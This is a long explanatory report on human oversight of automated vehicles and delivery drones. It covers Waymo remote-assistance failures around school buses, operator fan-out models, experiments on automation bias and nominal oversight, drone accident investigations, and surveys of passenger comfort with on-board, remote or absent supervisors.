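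The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain the agent's answer. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the Waymo agents without US licences work overseas, and the typical delay to Waymo's American centres is far too short to hide a bus that stood still while several cars passed.

The agent may have looked at the wrong moment or at the wrong part of the picture. A flashing light is dark some of the time, and four drivers had just driven past as if the bus were not loading. Waymo also measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which gives them some reason to hurry.

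The wording of the question may have contributed too. The agent had to judge two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could refer to either. The agent also had to label a picture rather than decide what the car should do. If the question had been "Is it legal to pass this bus now?", the agent might have looked for the stop arms and the children before replying. Because a wrong "No" could have sent the car towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have held up an empty car for perhaps a minute, it would have been safer to keep the car stopped unless the agent confirmed that the stop arms were in.

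The companies' promise that their cars will reject bad advice is easier to keep for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path through a parked van, the software can reject it because the sensors detect the van. But a car sends an agent a query such as whether a bus has its signals on when the software can't reliably determine the answer itself, so it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. Collision avoidance would still have been working as the car drove past the bus, and might well have stopped it for a child in the road, but would not have kept it from breaking the law.

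The car was designed to rely too heavily on the agent. It had correctly stopped for the bus, then moved off because of one word from the agent, who was in another state. This was not a typical case of automation bias, because the software had not advised the agent that the road was clear.

### The recall and the federal query

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and afterwards a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

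The fix stops the car from prioritizing keeping out of the way when a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It would do little good if an agent had told the car that the signals were off. The January incident therefore shows that the fix was not enough, though it may have worked as Waymo designed it.

Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January, Austin's school district had documented 23 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, some after the recall. The district asked the company to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. By those figures illegal passes were rare, but a school district has good reason to worry about a fault that persists after a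 repair. The NTSB is also investigating another pass, on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but part of that period was the summer holiday, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

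Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. It will need to separate incidents in which the car drove on by itself from those in which it followed an agent's answer. A software update might fix the first kind, but the second also calls for better questions to agents or better training for them. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* estimates that the NTSB's final report could take 12 to 24 months from the start of its investigation in January 2026.

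### Handling several cars at once

Waymo's agents handle one request at a time, but other designs give people more to do. Researchers have tested how many requests a person can handle at once and how well people monitor a small fleet.

Colley and colleagues asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through roadworks. Participants received between one and four requests at once and had two minutes to resolve them all. They used three methods in turn: drawing a path by dragging the mouse, placing a series of points for the car to follow, and choosing from paths that the software offered. Participants could handle several requests at once, but their performance got worse. In pilot tests, four simultaneous requests had already been very demanding. People resolved the fewest requests when drawing paths by hand, and they preferred choosing from the software's options.

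Choosing a path is easier than drawing one partly because covering the whole stretch of road took at least three inputs with the offered paths, compared with ten when drawing. But choosing also makes it easy to accept whatever the software proposes, and a person with four cars waiting has little time to consider whether a better route is missing from the list. The simulated cars avoided collisions but did not check whether a path led out of the roadworks, so a poor choice could leave a car stuck. The experiment left out network delay, which would make the task harder in real life.

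In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied monitoring instead. Twenty-four people watched video from three, five, seven or nine cars at a time in 15-minute trials. They had to notice when a car was stuck and hand it over to another operator. Each video had a timer showing how long the car had been stationary and a short message explaining why. After ten seconds, the video's border usually turned amber.

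The researchers sometimes withheld the amber alert, and people then intervened more often, both when a car needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected people to miss more of the cars that needed help. Bogg and Birrell think the alert reassured people that the system had registered the stop, so they felt less pressure to act. The alert therefore reduced needless interventions but also prevented some useful ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A needless intervention wastes an operator's time, while a missed one could leave a car blocking an ambulance.

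The result may not apply to people who have never had the alert. Participants had learned to expect it, so its absence may have looked like a fault and prompted them to act.

The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which participants couldn't see from the forward-facing camera. Some suggested adding an interior view or a message about the passengers' progress.

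The car's messages had the strongest influence. People helped 92% of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. This works well as long as the messages are right. If a stuck car reports that it is waiting in traffic, people who rely on the message will probably leave it there, which would be an omission error. In the trials, each car also had a possible problem about once every ten minutes, so a person watching nine cars saw nearly one a minute. Someone watching a more reliable fleet would have much less to do and could more easily stop paying attention.

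## Operators who supervise drones

A robotaxi sends a request for help when its software can't determine what to do, but a pilot responsible for dozens of Wing's drones usually has to notice problems without an alert, because the drones take orders, fly to customers and return to base on their own. The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often each needs attention and whether several need it at once.

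### From one aircraft to many

A person who supervises one aircraft can concentrate when mistakes are most dangerous. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes test flights of a two-seat aeroplane with software that can taxi, take off, cruise and land. During take-off, the test pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengages the software. In the cruise, where the software flew more precisely than the pilot, the pilot gradually came to trust it and moved the hand away. The evidence is thin, because only two pilots and three engineers took part, and they rated their trust afterwards from recordings. Still, it makes sense to relax in the cruise and be ready to act at take-off.

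If a pilot has 80 drones in the air and each flight lasts three minutes, a drone takes off about every two seconds and another lands just as often, so the pilot never has a quiet period. The pilot can't follow each drone, let alone steer it. This works only if the software reliably keeps every drone stable and on course, because a pilot who has to rescue one drone stops supervising the other 79.

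### How many drones one person can handle

In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall developed a simple way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. The estimate is based on neglect time, which is how long a drone can fly acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then spends on it.

Each drone goes through a cycle of neglect followed by interaction, and occupies the operator only during the interaction. The number of drones one person can handle is therefore the length of the cycle divided by the interaction time:

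(neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly on its own for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The formula gives 120 ÷ 20 + 1, or seven drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator spends 20 seconds on each of the other six, then returns to the first as it needs attention again.

Engineering professor Missy Cummings and her colleagues argued that this estimate is too high because it ignores the time a drone may wait while the operator notices that it needs help and works out what it has been doing. If this wait adds 20 seconds to each interaction, the formula gives 120 ÷ 40 + 1, so the operator can handle only four drones.

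That calculation assumes the operator can't use the extra 20 seconds to help another drone. This is true of time spent regaining awareness, but less so of time a drone spends in a queue, because the operator is already busy with another drone. The main problem then is the delay, which may be acceptable if the waiting drone can hover safely but may not be if its battery is failing.

*FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality table for controlling fleets of inspection drones. In three pilot studies, operators took about 51 seconds to replan a route, 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS, and 5 seconds to relaunch a drone that had finished charging. On average, a drone needed one of these tasks about every 263 seconds, and half of these tasks were relaunches. At these rates, one person can handle nine to twelve drones, depending on the mix of the two slower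 tasks.

The formula assumes that the drones will need help one at a time, but a storm can affect all of them at once. It also assumes that the operator always knows which drone needs attention.

The most serious omission is the quality of the operator's decisions. An operator who takes two seconds to approve whatever the software proposes appears able to handle 61 drones (120 ÷ 2 + 1), so automation bias is counted as efficiency. A company that used handling times to set its staffing could therefore assign the most drones to the operators who check proposals least carefully.

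### When the fleet grows but the work does not

Fan-out is a poor guide when the pilot rarely deals with individual drones. According to Adams and colleagues, pilots in the Oregon State experiment with Wing could essentially only pause the system, so that no more drones left, or order a landing. Landing orders are very rare, and the experiment did not include them. Pausing launches takes one decision whether 25 or 100 drones are in the air.

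Before analysing the results, the researchers modelled workload as rising with the logarithm of the number of drones:

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

Here *a* is the workload from one drone and *n* is the number of drones. The formula is based on the idea that people scan a crowded screen more efficiently than one item at a time. Going from 30 drones to 76, roughly the averages in the small and large trials, raises the workload in this formula by about 17%. The full model still predicted that pilots would be overloaded with either fleet, but workload estimates from heart rate, eye movements and other measurements stayed in the normal range or below it throughout.

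Adams and colleagues concluded that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, but that claim is too strong for a study of six pilots. All six also supervised the larger fleet after an hour's practice with the smaller one, so what they had learned could have offset some of the extra work.

The pilots were also less attentive to the weather than their workload scores might suggest. In the trials with the smaller fleet, four of the six had not paused deliveries when the experimenters questioned them about two minutes after the weather report changed to show high winds. Three still gave wrong answers more than three minutes later. These look like omission errors, in which the pilots carried on because the drones kept flying and no alarm sounded. The report was a few lines of coded text in a corner of the screen, which probably made the change easier to miss.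 The pilots did better the second time.

*GURU* (2026) cites less encouraging field studies from a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 air and ground robots but repeatedly became overloaded. Julie Adams, who led the Wing experiment, also led that research. The results probably differ because DARPA wanted a commander who could direct a swarm's tactics, whereas Wing's pilots mostly watch for other aircraft and bad weather. A regulator who sets a maximum number of drones per pilot would need to know which kind of work the pilot is doing.

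### Checking what a drone reports

Operators who have to check individual drones can run out of time even with small fleets. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people watched several drones and had to confirm or reject the drones' reports about their surroundings. One participant concentrated on keeping two nearby drones from colliding and failed to check another drone's report of mist. Even an expert in the study had time to read the details for only one drone.

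Trust matters when an operator has to decide which drones to check. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation in which experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others.

That is good calibration if only one drone has a broken part, but risky if they all run the same software. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed four minutes apart during tests in Oregon, according to DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 drones crashed* (2025). Faulty altitude readings had led the software to shut off the propellers in mid-air. The first drone was at 217 feet, a fall of about four seconds, so no pilot could have saved it. But its crash was a good reason to distrust the second drone.

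### Faas and colleagues' experiment

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how restricting an overseer's choices affects feelings of responsibility. In it, 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos alongside readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Ten seconds before each video ended, a tone warned of a critical situation, such as a failing propeller or an approaching tree. The video then disappeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place.

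A simulated AI adviser greyed out the actions it did not recommend. One group of participants could select all six actions, and the others could select four, two or one. In each of the first nine scenarios, exactly one action would save the drone, and the adviser always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for that crash.

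Over the first nine scenarios, the group with one action chose more accurately than each of the other groups and decided faster. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another overall. The group with one action also felt less responsible for the final crash, while the other three groups again did not differ significantly. People with one action were less inclined to think they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it.

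*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports other measurements from the same experiment. The group with one action felt less autonomous and generally found the task less meaningful, and these differences grew over the ten scenarios. This matters for people who do the job all day, although we can't tell from ten short videos what would happen after a year.

In the groups with a choice, people who felt more autonomous were more accurate. Feeling autonomous may have made them try harder. But they learned after every scenario whether they had saved the drone, so success may equally have made them feel more autonomous.

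Narrowing six actions to two did not clearly help, possibly because of how the researchers picked the second action. They kept the wrong answer that people in an earlier study had chosen most often, so the adviser removed only the less tempting mistakes. A statistical model in the 2024 paper suggests that about half of the two-action group got the first scenario right, as they would have by guessing, but the group improved later.

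### Nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally in charge but has no real influence on what happens. The group offered one action was close to this. Its members could accept or reject the action, and rejecting it never saved the drone. They rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Their high accuracy was the adviser's accuracy, and software could have carried out the same actions without waiting up to seven seconds for a click.

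The lower sense of responsibility in this group was therefore reasonable. It is more troubling that the other groups felt more responsible for the crash, because they had no more power to prevent it. Having several buttons to choose from seems to have mattered more to them than whether any of the buttons worked, though some may have believed that a different choice would have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". A company that gave its operators several useless options could lead them to willingly accept blame for crashes they had no way to prevent.

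The experiment provides much weaker evidence about safety. The adviser had been right all nine times before the last scenario, and no real system is that reliable. If it had been wrong one time in ten, people limited to its single recommendation would have crashed at least one drone in ten. They might still have done better than the other groups, whose accuracy after the first scenario was roughly 50% to 70% according to the same model. But the participants were members of the public with no particular experience of drones, and trained pilots should do better on their own.

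The last scenario does not measure automation bias either, because rejecting the recommended action would not have saved the drone. Even if all 22 rejections in the one-action group came in that scenario, about two-thirds of the group did not reject an action that crashed the drone, but this does not show a high rate of commission errors. An experiment that tests whether people catch bad recommendations has to include some bad recommendations and a better action that people can take instead.

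Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when the human contributes so little. For the one-action group in this experiment, the answer would be no. If the adviser could make mistakes, the answer would depend on whether the operator had information the adviser lacked and enough time to use it.

### How delivery companies staff their flights

Wing has pilots in offices and workers on the ground, but software makes most of the routine decisions. The Oregon State experiment assigned 80 or 100 drones to one pilot, more than Wing's pilots normally supervised at the time. It also left out one task of a real shift, talking to workers at the launch sites.

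Amazon uses people on the ground to look for hazards that its maps may not show. At its site in Tolleson, Arizona, ground surveillance crews normally did rooftop scans of the surrounding area every morning and again around midday, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of federal accident records. When a drone comes down, a recovery team collects it, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

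Scanning twice a day takes little effort, and most obstacles don't move, but one that appears just after the morning scan can go unnoticed for hours.

### Two drones and one crane

This happened in Tolleson on 1 October 2025. The crew scanned the area at about 6:58 am and found nothing in the way. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up a mobile crane about a mile and a quarter from the launch site. Its boom rose to nearly 200 feet, about the drones' planned altitude.

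The first drone took off shortly after 9:47 and hit the crane less than two minutes later. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and began to inspect the damage. A second drone then flew into the same crane, which was no longer moving. Both drones were badly damaged, and a battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

The federal investigators' factual account gives no probable cause and makes no finding about what the person supervising the flights could have done, but it allows some inferences. A supervisor without a live picture would have had little chance of saving the first drone, because the latest scan had found no obstacle there. But data from the first drone stopped at 9:49:03, and the second drone left at 9:56:25, according to its own record in NTSB Reports (2025), so someone had more than seven minutes to pause departures.

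That person might not have known why the first drone had disappeared, since a lost connection can look much like a crash. But pausing departures for a few minutes would only have delayed some parcels, and the software could have done it automatically. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this kind of hazard, because it is based on how often each drone needs help and not on whether one drone's failure is a sign of danger on the next drone's route.

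Some accidents leave an operator no time to intervene. In 2019, a delivery drone in Zurich automatically ended its flight about a minute after take-off and released a parachute, but the connecting line broke and the drone fell to the forest floor, according to *Safety recommendation no. 553* (2019) from the STSB, the Swiss accident investigators. Once the line had broken, an operator could do nothing useful. People nearby did not hear the alarm that should have warned them.

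Federal investigators are looking into another Amazon drone crash. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that the drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit in November. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) notes that the crash came as delivery companies were expanding ahead of a new federal rule.

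### When the pilot sees the problem

Adams and colleagues cite drone light shows as a compelling example of one person managing many aircraft. Successful shows support that view, but two failed shows are better evidence of what the pilot can do when the automation goes wrong.

In July 2023 a pilot in Melbourne launched 500 drones over the harbour and soon noticed, both by eye and from errors on the control computer, that many were out of position. The swarm still continued automatically towards the show area, according to *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, a report by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. Eventually 427 drones fell into the water. The pilot was paying attention but, according to Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*, had not known that the software could display the wind speed affecting the drones.

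At a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, a drone struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB's final report, published in September 2026, found that the pilot continued the show after losing control of 43 drones, according to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The pilot told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. That is plausible, since a command to hundreds of drones in close formation could cause more collisions, and the drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute.

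The pilot had a better opportunity before take-off. The flight area was 59 feet out of position, which brought the drones closer to the crowd, and the pilot had not updated the virtual boundary meant to contain them. The pilot later acknowledged that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have changed the outcome.

The company, Sky Elements, now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists and independent verification of the settings. The verification is probably more valuable than the second pilot, because students in Skitka's study caught no more of the automation's errors in pairs than alone. A separate check before take-off gives someone a specific task and enough time to do it.

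A second pilot can introduce a new source of failure. In March 2025 an uncrewed aircraft with both a remote pilot and a safety pilot crashed in Warwickshire while approaching a landing site beside Coventry Hospital, during preparations for a demonstration. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, found that a software bug combined with a mismatch between the two pilots' controls had shut the aircraft down in flight. The safety pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" at takeoff.

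## Whether a human in the loop makes people feel safer

Supervisors can miss failures whether they are inside the vehicle or remote, but passengers may still find them reassuring. The largest direct comparison is *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars* (Kaszas and Roberts, 2023), which used interviews with 27,565 people across Europe in September 2019. About 70% said they would be comfortable travelling in a fully automated vehicle if a human supervised it from inside. That fell to 37% with a remote supervisor and 22% with none.

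People who have ridden in automated buses and shuttles are much more positive about them. But most of these passengers had a staff member on board, so their answers are weaker evidence than they seem of how they would feel without one.

### Moving the supervisor out of the vehicle

The interviews were part of Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. Interviewers visited people at home and explained that an automated vehicle drives itself without needing its user to intervene. They showed pictures of a shuttle bus, a car and a truck, then asked how comfortable each person would be travelling in such a vehicle under three conditions.

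| Human supervisor | Totally comfortable | Fairly comfortable | Not very comfortable | Not at all comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | 33.5% | 36.2% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| Remote | 10.4% | 26.2% | 31.6% | 29.0% |
| None | 6.6% | 15.2% | 26.3% | 48.6% |

The remaining 3% or so didn't know or gave no answer.

Earlier studies had mostly compared SAE levels, so the vehicle's abilities changed along with the amount of supervision. In this study, the vehicle always drove itself and only the supervisor changed, which makes it easier to isolate the supervisor's effect.

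Comfort drops by 33 percentage points when the supervisor moves out of the vehicle, and by another 15 when there is no supervisor. More than two-thirds of the total drop happens while a human is still supervising. A company could truthfully promise a human in the loop whether that person was on board or in an office, but passengers don't see the two as equivalent.

Kaszas and Roberts suggest that people are reluctant to let machines make decisions with moral consequences. They cite research in which people preferred a human decision-maker even after learning that an algorithm performed better. That reluctance could explain why so few people are happy with no supervisor, but not the bigger drop, because a remote supervisor can make moral decisions too. A simpler explanation is that people doubted whether someone far away could act in time. If so, their doubt was reasonable, since Waymo says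 that requests to its remote agents are not meant to prevent collisions.

The question also described more supervision than most robotaxi passengers get. "Remote supervision" suggests somebody is watching the trip, whereas a Waymo agent normally gets involved when the car sends a question. People who understood this might be less comfortable than the 37% figure implies.

The order of the survey's percentages is more reliable than their exact values, for two reasons. First, each person answered all three questions together, which invites comparison. People asked only about a remote supervisor might have rated the idea more highly. Second, the percentages are not weighted by population. Malta, with about half a million people, supplied roughly 500 interviews, while Germany, with more than 80 million, supplied about 1,500. Weighting would change the figures but is unlikely to close gaps this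 large.

### Who wants a supervisor and who would rather not

People in Sweden, Denmark and Finland were more comfortable than most Europeans with autonomous vehicles that had a human supervisor, either on board or remote. Without any supervisor, their comfort dropped well below that of people in Eastern European countries such as Poland and Romania. The Dutch were among the most open to a supervised vehicle but among the least comfortable with an unsupervised one. A company that tested public opinion in Amsterdam with safety operators on board could badly misjudge how people there would react once it removed the operators.

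Some people preferred less supervision. Some rated a remote supervisor above one in the vehicle, and fewer preferred no supervisor to a supervised option. Romania, Hungary and Poland accounted for 24% of the people who preferred less supervision at some point, but only 10.8% of the whole sample.

Kaszas and Roberts think lower trust in other people might explain this pattern, though they did not test the idea. It is plausible, because people who don't trust strangers would take little comfort from having one at the controls. Other respondents may have thought that a human would interfere with a machine that drives better, or may have wanted the vehicle to themselves.

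The gap in comfort between men and women grew as supervision fell. After allowing for age, education, country and other differences, Kaszas and Roberts found that men's odds of giving a more comfortable answer were 1.12 times women's with a supervisor in the vehicle, 1.39 times with a remote one and 1.73 times with none. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At these ratios, if 70% of women were comfortable with a supervisor in the vehicle, about 72% of comparable men would be. If 20% of women were comfortable with no supervisor, about 30% of comparable men would be.

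The survey did not ask people for their reasons, so the gap could reflect worries about crashes, about other passengers or about both.

Attitudes to companies also mattered more when there was no human on board. Without a supervisor, people who were not at all comfortable sharing data with private companies had 0.29 times the odds of people who were totally comfortable with it. With a supervisor in the vehicle, the ratio was 0.87, which was not statistically different from 1. Trust in the company would plausibly matter more when none of its staff are present. The pattern was reversed for sharing data with public authorities, which is harder to explain. There the ratio was 0.29 with a supervisor on board and 0.60 without one.

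People who had heard about automated vehicles in the previous year were more comfortable than others with a vehicle that had a supervisor on board, but no more comfortable with an unsupervised one. Publicity might persuade people to try supervised vehicles without making them more willing to accept unsupervised ones. A survey taken at one time can't establish this, because people who were already keen on the technology may have been more likely to notice news about it.

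### Imagined rides and real ones

In 2019, almost nobody in Europe could have based their answer on experience. Robotaxis have since become a large business in the United States, but even there 93% of adults had never ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Most people who answer questions about these cars are still guessing how riding in one would feel.

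Those guesses can change quickly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Survey Data from Automated Shuttle Pilot in North Carolina* (2026) describes a shuttle that carried 1,718 passengers around a 1.6-mile route in a park in Cary over 13 weeks in 2023. Participants' perceptions of its safety improved by 20 percentage points after they rode.

Stated intentions are also not a good guide to behaviour. In a Swedish shuttle trial by Guo and colleagues, they did not strongly predict how much people used the service. Some of the 78% of Europeans who did not say they were comfortable without a supervisor might still take an empty robotaxi if it arrived first on a wet night, and some who said they were comfortable might change their minds when they saw nobody inside.

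The survey is good evidence that people like the idea of a human on board, but much weaker evidence of what they will accept once driverless vehicles are common. Researchers have also questioned passengers as they got off driverless vehicles.

### Passengers with an operator on board

In June and July 2023, a 15-seat electric minibus ran between a business park in Oxfordshire and Didcot Parkway railway station. It could drive itself, but an operator sat at the wheel. *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services* (Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of the 115 passengers who answered agreed that they felt safe because a human operator was on board. Nearly half chose the strongest level of agreement on a seven-point scale.

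The 88% figure doesn't establish that the operator made passengers feel safe, because the statement combined two claims, that the passenger felt safe and that the operator was the reason. Passengers who felt safe because the bus was slow had no obvious way to answer. The same share, 88%, agreed with a statement that didn't mention the operator, that they felt safe at low speed. At high speed, 72% agreed that they felt safe, though the operator was still there.

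These passengers were a reasonable test group in that few had come for the novelty. Most were going to or from the station, and 91% would otherwise have taken another bus. However, 63% described themselves as often among the first to try new technology.

In a larger Scottish trial, the autonomous CAVForth bus carried up to 36 people on a 22 km route between the edge of Edinburgh and Fife, at up to 80 km/h and partly on motorway. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, and another member of staff looked after the passengers. Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues collected 490 questionnaires in the summer of 2023 for *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views*. Of those who replied, 95% felt the bus had been driven safely, but only 38% of the 415 who answered a further question said they would have been comfortable with no staff on board.

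Even if all 75 people who did not answer that question had been comfortable, the share would still have been under half. The group was also fairly sympathetic to the technology, since 83% were there to try it out and two-thirds were men. But over a third were older than 65, which probably lowered the share.

Praising the driving is consistent with still wanting staff on board. Passengers may have given the safety driver some of the credit for a safe trip, and they may also have wanted someone there for reasons unrelated to driving. A person on board can take the wheel, deter an aggressive passenger and help when something goes wrong. The Scottish question was about removing both members of staff at once, so we can't tell from the answers which of these tasks mattered most to passengers.

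### When the operator keeps taking over

Adeel and colleagues also interviewed 12 minibus passengers, none of whom reported feeling unsafe. Several said the operator made them more comfortable. One said the bus had stopped on a roundabout and another vehicle had overtaken it before the operator took over. The passenger found this unusual but not upsetting.

Passengers were confident that the operator could take control at once. They were probably overconfident, judging by the simulator studies of takeovers. A trained operator on a slow bus should do better than the volunteers in those studies, but is still unlikely to take control at once.

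The same operator could also make passengers doubt the bus, because takeovers that reassured them during a trip made them less confident about a future trip without an operator. Before travelling, one interviewee would not have been much bothered by an empty driver's seat, but became more nervous about the idea after estimating that the operator took control 60% of the time. Another wasn't worried on board because the operator handled all the complicated parts, but wanted to see many more automated trips before riding without one.

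Passengers could easily mistake a takeover meant to save time for one meant to prevent a crash, because the two look much alike from the passenger seats. Interviewees said the operator often took control at busy junctions because the software was slow to pull out into traffic. A bus that waits too long at a roundabout is annoying but may be perfectly safe.

The researchers did nine of the 12 interviews in the first phase of the trial, when some passengers could tell whether the bus was driving itself only by watching the operator. The project later added a screen that showed this, which made it easier for passengers to judge the software fairly but also made each takeover more obvious. The bus's performance also improved between the phases, so later passengers may have seen fewer takeovers than the interviews suggest.

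Two passengers were disappointed to see a driver because it made the trip look so much like an ordinary bus ride. One had hoped to make a video of it.

Fonzone and colleagues cite a Spanish trial of a tourist bus, in which Ariza-Álvarez and colleagues found that riding with a safety operator encouraged people to try unstaffed services. That seems to conflict with the nervous passenger in Oxfordshire, but both reactions make sense if passengers judge the bus by how often the operator has to grab the wheel.

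Seeing an operator do nothing is weak evidence that a bus can run without one, though. If the operator has to step in on one trip in seven, a passenger has less than a 5% chance of taking 20 trips without seeing it happen, so 20 trips without an intervention are good evidence that the true rate is lower. But a bus that needed intervention on one trip in eight, or even one in a hundred, would still be far from ready to run without an operator. Passengers would need thousands of good trips to learn that a bus doesn't need its operator, although a single bad trip can show them that it does.

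### Talking to passengers while watching the road

*Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles* (Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-week trial at the University of Utah in which the operator did much of the reassuring by talking to passengers. The shuttle made a loop of about half a mile in around 15 minutes. The researchers surveyed 70 people before they rode and 236 afterwards, and filmed 19 people who rode more than once. The operator spent more time talking with passengers than on anything else and tried to build their trust.

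People who had ridden more often reported better experiences and were more confident that the shuttle would get them to their destination. The correlations were modest, at 0.16 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation. People who disliked their first ride had little reason to take another, which may explain some of the effect. On video, repeat riders chatted more and made more comments predicting what the shuttle would do next, which suggests they had begun to understand how it behaved.

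Emergency stops had the opposite effect. Passengers who went through at least one reported a worse experience and were more likely to think the operator needed to intervene. A sudden stop may mean the shuttle has correctly detected a hazard, but passengers who can't see the hazard feel only the jolt.

Carriero and colleagues concluded that displays, signs and sounds would have to take over the operator's role in building trust before the shuttle could run without one. That is reasonable, but a screen can't answer an unexpected question or notice that someone looks frightened. The study shows what the operator did, but because no group rode without one, it doesn't show how passengers would have felt alone.

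Making one person do both jobs is less safe, because an operator who is chatting to a passenger is not giving the road full attention, however calm the passenger feels. The Scottish trial avoided this by giving the customer service job to somebody else, which meant paying a second wage. Divided attention hardly matters on a half-mile loop at walking pace, but it could be serious on a motorway.

### Riding with nobody on board

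A few researchers have removed the visible human supervisor. *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers* (Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 study in which an Austrian team sent 16 volunteers on four short trips in a self-driving shuttle with no steward, on a closed track near Salzburg. On one trip, each volunteer rode alone. Another included an actor who played loud music and sat too close, and a third had more passengers than the shuttle could legally carry. On the last trip, the shuttle stopped without warning and stayed there for about six minutes unless the passengers acted.

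After every trip, all the volunteers said they had felt "safe" or "very safe", and 73% of the answers were "very safe". When they described what had affected how safe they felt, they mentioned the shuttle's driving style in 35% of their comments and their own trust in technology in 33%. They mentioned driving style less often as they gained experience.

This is encouraging for companies that want to run vehicles without staff, but the conditions were very gentle. Each ride covered 150 metres in about 90 seconds, with no other traffic. The volunteers had answered advertisements for a driverless shuttle, and 13 of the 16 were men, who were more comfortable than women with unsupervised vehicles in the European survey. The experiment also tested remote supervision rather than no supervision, because the researchers had told the volunteers that their trips would be supervised, that a control room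 could see and hear them and that they could press an emergency button.

Other researchers have hidden a driver in the vehicle, which lets them study passengers' reactions while a capable human drives. In a German study summarised by Fonzone and colleagues, Weschke and colleagues modified an ordinary shuttle so that its 65 passengers could not see the driver. The passengers were generally satisfied. Luger-Bazinger and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Ekman and colleagues, in which people trusted a supposedly automated car more when it drove defensively and predictably. These results suggest that a smooth ride can provide some of the reassurance that people expect from a visible driver.

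Neither result shows that a smooth ride is enough to make a vehicle safe. Passengers can judge braking and cornering within minutes, but they can learn very little from a smooth ride about how the vehicle will handle a rare emergency. A company could make its cars feel safer without making them any safer, either by making the braking gentler or by putting someone in the front seat who rarely watches the road.

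### Protection from other passengers

How safe people feel on a bus depends partly on who else is on board. Fonzone and colleagues cite a Spanish study by Rosell and Allen of 1,062 shuttle passengers. Women were more satisfied with the shuttle than men were, but more reluctant to use it alone, particularly because there would be no staff to deal with trouble on board. A conductor might have reassured these women, even one who couldn't drive. Better software would not have, because they had no particular complaint about how the shuttle drove.

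California's regulators had the same concern. They restricted shared rides in the state's early driverless pilots because strangers would be travelling together without a driver, according to Streetsblog California's *California Readying Rules for Automated Vehicle Ride-Hailing* (2020). The ride-hailing company Lyft objected that strangers already share train carriages without direct supervision. They do, but a carriage usually has more witnesses and more room to move away than the back of a car. Others proposed cabin cameras, emergency buttons and a way to talk to remote staff through an app.

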